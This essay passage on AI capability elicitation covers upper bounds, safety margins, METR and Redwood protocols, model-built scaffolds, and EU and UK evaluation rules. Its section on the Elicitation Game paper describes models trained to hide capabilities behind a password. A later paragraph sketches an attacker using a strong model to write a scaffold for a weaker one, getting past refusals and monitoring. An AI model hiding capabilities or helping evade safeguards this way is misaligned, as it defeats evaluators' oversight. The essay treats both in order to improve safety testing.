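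Khan's result is also uncertain because he tested one company's models on one benchmark and ran each combination once. The full name he gives for the newest model contains a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which version he used. The study is valuable mainly because he tried the same instructions on successive models, which few others have done. Its result also fits Nori and colleagues' finding about worked examples and o1-preview.

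An evaluator who reuses a scaffold on a newer model can check for both problems with two extra runs, one without the instructions written for older models and one with the developer's recommended memory settings. A clearly higher score in either run would mean that the old setup was understating the new model's capability. On ARC-AGI-3, the run with the recommended memory settings cost about $7,000 less than the best Standard run.

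## What a safety decision can infer after the model or scaffold has changed

Safety decisions about a model usually depend on what it can't do, so they need an upper bound on its capability. If the model solves 35% of the tasks, that score is a lower bound under the tested conditions. It is also an upper bound only if the evaluators elicited the model at least as well as any real user would:

highest S the evaluators reached ≥ highest S that real users can reach

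The left side stops changing when the test ends. The right side can rise whenever somebody publishes a better scaffold or tokens get cheaper.

Lower bounds on capability are more dependable than upper bounds, but a success may come from a leaked answer or a lucky guess, and a model that succeeds once may not succeed consistently. In its example protocol for testing autonomous models, METR (2024) argues that a model with a 10% success rate on routine tasks is extremely unlikely to complete a plan that needs dozens of them in a row. For a task such as building a biological weapon, where one success in many attempts would be enough, METR would probably give the model ten times the budget and let it decide how to divide that budget between attempts.

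Chance affects upper bounds too. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, but the margin of error includes that threshold, then under METR's protocol the developer should rerun all the tasks or treat the model as above it. Rerunning a test until the result looks safe will eventually produce a safe result by luck, so METR also asks for a statistical correction.

### A new model, a new scaffold or a larger budget

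How much of an old result carries over depends on what has changed.

| Change | Old success | Old failure |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same scaffold | Probably carries over, but needs a rerun | Doesn't rule out success by the new model |
| New scaffold, same model | Still stands | Stands only if the new scaffold is no better |
| Larger budget, same model and scaffold | Still stands | Stands only if the score had stopped rising |

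A newer model can usually do what its predecessor did, but it may fail in the old scaffold for reasons unrelated to capability, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Under METR's guidelines, if a new model is noticeably worse than earlier ones at following instructions or using its tools, the evaluator hasn't elicited it properly and shouldn't treat its failures as evidence that it lacks the capability.

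New scaffolds for an old model remain a concern as long as people can run that model. A company can retire a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Evaluators may therefore need to keep testing some old models long after better ones come out.

An old failure can also be misleading if the budget has since grown. METR's protocol recommends a budget of at least twice what a person would charge for the task. In 2024, METR added that agents generally didn't make good use of much larger budgets. It is no longer safe to assume this, because AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving after 100 million tokens. The token budget can also grow without more spending, because the same money buys more tokens when prices fall.

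### Why an upper bound needs repeated tests

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains that if a red team can't do something with a model, people who might misuse the model probably can't either, provided the team has at least as much skill and labour as they do. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists likely to try, and each member is probably more skilled.

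This reasoning works while the model and the methods for using it stay the same. Once scaffolds and training methods improve, the developer would need a red team that could stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and no company can assemble one. Redwood suggests forecasting the improvements or monitoring them. To monitor them, the developer treats time as a series of periods with roughly constant conditions, and repeats the test with the latest methods as conditions change. The red team should be able to keep up with a lone attacker, because both can read the same published research.

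The developer also has to be able to act on a worse result. Redwood's argument depends on the model remaining secure on the developer's servers, where the company can restrict access or add safeguards. If the model is available for download, the developer can use a later test to warn people about the danger but can't withdraw the model.

Comparing labour and skill is also less reliable when someone else has already done the work. An attacker doesn't need the skill to build Incalmo if its code is online. A large red team that doesn't try the published toolkits could therefore set a worse upper bound than two people who do.

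### METR's safety margin

A developer has to leave room for improvements that could come before the next test. Under METR's protocol, the developer runs the tests, combines the results into one score, adjusts that score for later training or elicitation, and compares it with thresholds set in advance. The adjustment is the safety margin, and its size depends on the decision. Before releasing a model for download, for instance, the developer has to allow for any fine-tuning that outsiders might do.

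METR's 2024 protocol used a simpler score than the fitted time horizons in its later charts. It sorts tasks into levels, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one below. It adds up the average success rates across the levels to get a total L, which corresponds to a horizon in hours of

H = 4^L / 60

On this scale, adding a fixed margin multiplies the horizon by a constant factor. Half a level doubles it, because 4^0.5 = 2. In METR's example, a model with an L of about 3.3 has a horizon of 1.7 hours, so half a level of margin would raise it to about 3.4 hours.

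METR also suggested a very conservative rule that avoided detailed estimates: a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even after a fourfold increase in effective training computation. Leading models passed one hour long ago by METR's later measure, so the rule no longer applies to them and developers need a defensible margin.

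To judge whether elicitation has gone far enough, METR asks whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score. If a developer's own team can't get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed an easy trick, and general progress on agents could later make large gains much easier. When evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that METR hadn't missed any elicitation techniques, but OpenAI could vouch only for the techniques it knew about.

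A margin is also hard to estimate from older models. METR's scaffold work in 2024 added only eight points to GPT-4's score. An evaluator who had used that as the margin for network attacks would have missed most of the 85 points that Incalmo added for Claude Sonnet 4. The eight-point estimate could be too high for other tasks, because METR left out some groups of tasks on which a trial agent never succeeded, and this may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

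Even with more measurements, the average gain would be a poor choice of margin. Suppose better scaffolds raised the scores of four earlier models by 3, 5, 8 and 20 points. A margin equal to the average, 9 points, would have been too small for one of the four. A margin of 20 would have covered them all, but the next model could still gain 30.

METR recommends checking each margin afterwards by having another team try to beat the original score, and later having evaluators compare the model's real performance with the projection. A record of how often past margins were too small would be a better basis for setting the next margin than a single measurement on GPT-4.

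### Capabilities that researchers hid on purpose

A developer can also set an upper bound too low because the evaluators missed a capability that existing methods could reveal. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody knows a model's true maximum. *The Elicitation Game*, a machine-learning conference paper, avoided this problem by training models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew what each model could do with the password, so they could check how much of that capability other methods recovered.

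They hid the capabilities using either standard password-locking or a new method based on circuit-breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing in chosen situations. They then tried to recover the capabilities through prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the capabilities of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered what the circuit-breaking method had hidden. The results suggest that combining techniques works better than using one alone. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

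An evaluator who checked the prompts only on multiple-choice questions might have trusted them on the code-writing task too, and missed the hidden ability. That is worrying for tests of network attacks, which resemble writing code more than answering multiple-choice questions. The paper doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary models, because the researchers deliberately made the capabilities hard to find. It also can't show whether a better method would take a model beyond the level the researchers already knew about, a limit that Redwood Research notes for this kind of experiment.

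Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a company's model, or can do so only through a restricted service. They should report this limit next to the score and use a larger margin, because they couldn't try the method that worked best in this experiment.

### Scaffolds built by stronger models

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger model could improve a weaker one by building a scaffold for it. Most of its experiments used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the weaker model. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want.

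Each builder model received the instructions, some sample code and 195 practice questions with answers. It wrote a scaffold, ran GPT-5.4-mini inside it, looked at the mistakes and revised the design, checking it about five times on average. A researcher then ran the finished scaffold on a test set of 3,900 questions that the builder couldn't see.

| System | Average accuracy across the four benchmarks |
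|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain prompt | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold it built for itself (average) | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, all model-built scaffolds (average) | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best model-built scaffold | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

GPT-5.5 built the best of the automatic scaffolds. All 57 runs scored higher than the plain prompt, and with scaffolds from ten of the 11 builder settings, GPT-5.4-mini outscored plain GPT-5.4 on average. Scores depended heavily on the quality of the builder. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 71.1% at Opus's lowest reasoning effort and 85.6% at its highest.

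The highest score people can reach with a fixed model depends partly on which other models exist to build its scaffold. A developer could test a small model, find that it fails, and never change it. A year later, anyone with access to a model that builds better scaffolds might get much better performance from the small one.

An attacker might use a strong model to improve a weak one instead of using the strong one directly. The strong model may refuse dangerous requests or run on a service that monitors its users, while the weak one may be free to download. A request for a general scaffold may look harmless, and the attacker would need the strong model only once, to write the scaffold.

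Some of the gain probably came from a poor baseline. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.2% on a benchmark with two possible answers per question, which is worse than guessing. Every scaffold enforced the answer format, and an evaluator following METR's guidelines would have fixed formatting problems before recording a score. GPT-5.4 without a scaffold may also have lost marks to formatting problems, and Qian and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 with a scaffold.

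Much of the remaining gain came from ordinary code. On BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of the questions on average, because the answer often depended on whether a character had seen something happen. On MuMA-ToM, which includes free-form dialogue, the share was about 36%. Runs in which code answered more questions tended to score higher. Incalmo also relied heavily on conventional software. Builders may find it harder to use code this way for dangerous tasks that follow no regular pattern.

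The experiment also shows why one model's gain is a poor margin for another. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash gained 11. A margin based on Gemini-3.5-flash's gain would have been about 15 points too small for GPT-5.4-mini. Even repeated builds with the same settings could differ by up to 20 points, so an evaluator who has only one scaffold built may get an unusually weak one.

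### An invented decision

Suppose a developer has set an alarm line of 60% on a test of network attacks, above which it must add stronger safeguards. The model's best score before release is 35%. The developer adds a margin of 15 points, which brings the score to 50%, so it releases the model without the extra safeguards. Four months later, an outside team publishes a new scaffold with which the same model scores 55%.

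| Stage | Best score | Margin | Adjusted score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 35% | 15 points | 50% | Release without extra safeguards |
| New scaffold, same margin | 55% | 15 points | 70% | Add safeguards |
| New scaffold, larger margin | 55% | 20 points | 75% | Add safeguards |

The score of 55% is still below the alarm line, but the new scaffold added 20 points, so the margin that the developer might argue was there to absorb such improvements has already proved too small. To leave the decision unchanged, the developer would have to argue that nobody can add another five points, despite that recent gain.

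A small task set makes this inference even harder. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 55% has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so the true success rate could already be above 60%.

After the new result, the developer can no longer use this test to claim that the model can't carry out a real attack, though the result doesn't prove that it can. METR's protocol often recommends building a better test at this point before spending heavily on protection against a risk that might not exist. Here the model is already in use, so the developer might restrict access in the meantime. METR also warns that developers may be under pressure to design the replacement test to give the answer they want, and calls for independent experts to examine new tests.

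Before release, the developer could have calculated the score at which its argument would stop holding. With an alarm line of 60% and a margin of 15 points, that score is 45%. If the developer had set a score of 45% or more as a trigger for review, the new scaffold would have led to an immediate review. With tests only every six months, it would have relied for two months on an upper bound that no longer held.

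### What official rules and company practice require

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the code's text for the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The margin should also account for how accurate similar assessments have been, which is close to the retrospective check METR recommends.

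The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's appendix on elicitation. The appendix requires companies to use methods that are at least state of the art and match both the abilities of potential attackers and the way the companies expect people to use the model. These methods include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and test-time computation. Companies could need two scaffolds, because a determined attacker may build one that ordinary users would not have.

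The Code also requires companies to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose in advance. They must tell the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, under what conditions their safety argument would no longer hold. They must also update their report if something seriously undermines that argument, such as further training, new tools, more computation while the model answers, or developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. If a company deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A company's most capable models generally need an updated report every six months.

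A company doesn't have to send the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't changed since the last report. It is unclear whether this exemption applies when somebody else publishes a better scaffold. The company could argue that no update is due because the model is the same, although people can now do more with it. The rule about developments that undermine earlier tests should cover this case, but it sets no fixed deadline for the update, which is due only "within a reasonable amount of time". The Code also suggests watching software repositories and public forums, where a company would be likely to find the new scaffold.

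The UK's approach is more about how to run an elicitation experiment than when to repeat one. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist its own researchers use to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep practice tasks separate from test tasks, fix obvious failures and try the available prompting methods. They report both successes and failures so that other teams don't repeat the failures. The institute also considers what skills, knowledge and computing power different attackers would have. This gives more practical guidance than the Code, but the published summary gives no date or event that would require a new test, and the checklist doesn't bind companies.

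There is less evidence about what the main developers require of themselves. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and found limited public evidence that it was doing so. One commenter added that the most capable version of a model usually doesn't exist on release day, because people later build better scaffolds for it. So even a company that fully kept OpenAI's commitment would have to test again later.

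The Future of Life Institute's comparison appears to credit Anthropic with using flexible token limits in its cyber tests and reporting results from five attempts in some of its tests on biological and other weapons. Those measures address the model's budget of tokens and attempts but do less to match an attacker with a custom toolkit. All of this evidence describes practice up to about 2025 and doesn't establish what either company's current framework requires when a new scaffold appears.

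### What to record and when to test again

Someone who wants to repeat a test a year later needs much more than the score. The evaluator should save or write down:

- the exact version of the model, including any fine-tuning and whether it still refused dangerous requests
- the scaffold's code and instructions, with its settings for memory and retained reasoning
- the limits on tokens, time and money, and whether the score was still rising when a run reached them
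- the number of attempts per task and how the system chose between them
- the reason for each failure, with the full record of the run
- the safety margin, the evidence for it and the score at which the decision would change.

When a new model comes out, the evaluator should run it and the old model in the same plain scaffold with equal budgets, and also run the new model in the old custom scaffold. If the old scaffold lowers the new model's score, the evaluator should adapt the scaffold before drawing conclusions. METR's guidelines recommend using the highest-performing version for the decision. With an average, low scores from a bad scaffold could obscure a dangerous result.

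Evaluators should also keep checking the old model for as long as people can use it. They can try promising new scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and repeat the full test only if the score rises. But with 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so a small test could easily miss a ten-point gain. Even a small rise should therefore be enough to justify a full test.

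A fixed schedule is useful as a backstop, but some events should lead to a new test straight away:

- further training, new tools or a larger budget for the model
- a new public or leaked scaffold that does clearly better on similar tasks
- a new model that builds much better scaffolds
- an incident in which somebody gets the model to do something it failed to do in the test.

Evaluators need to test the model again before the developer makes it available for download, using fine-tuning and the best scaffolds they can find or build, because the developer won't be able to withdraw the model if a later result is worse.
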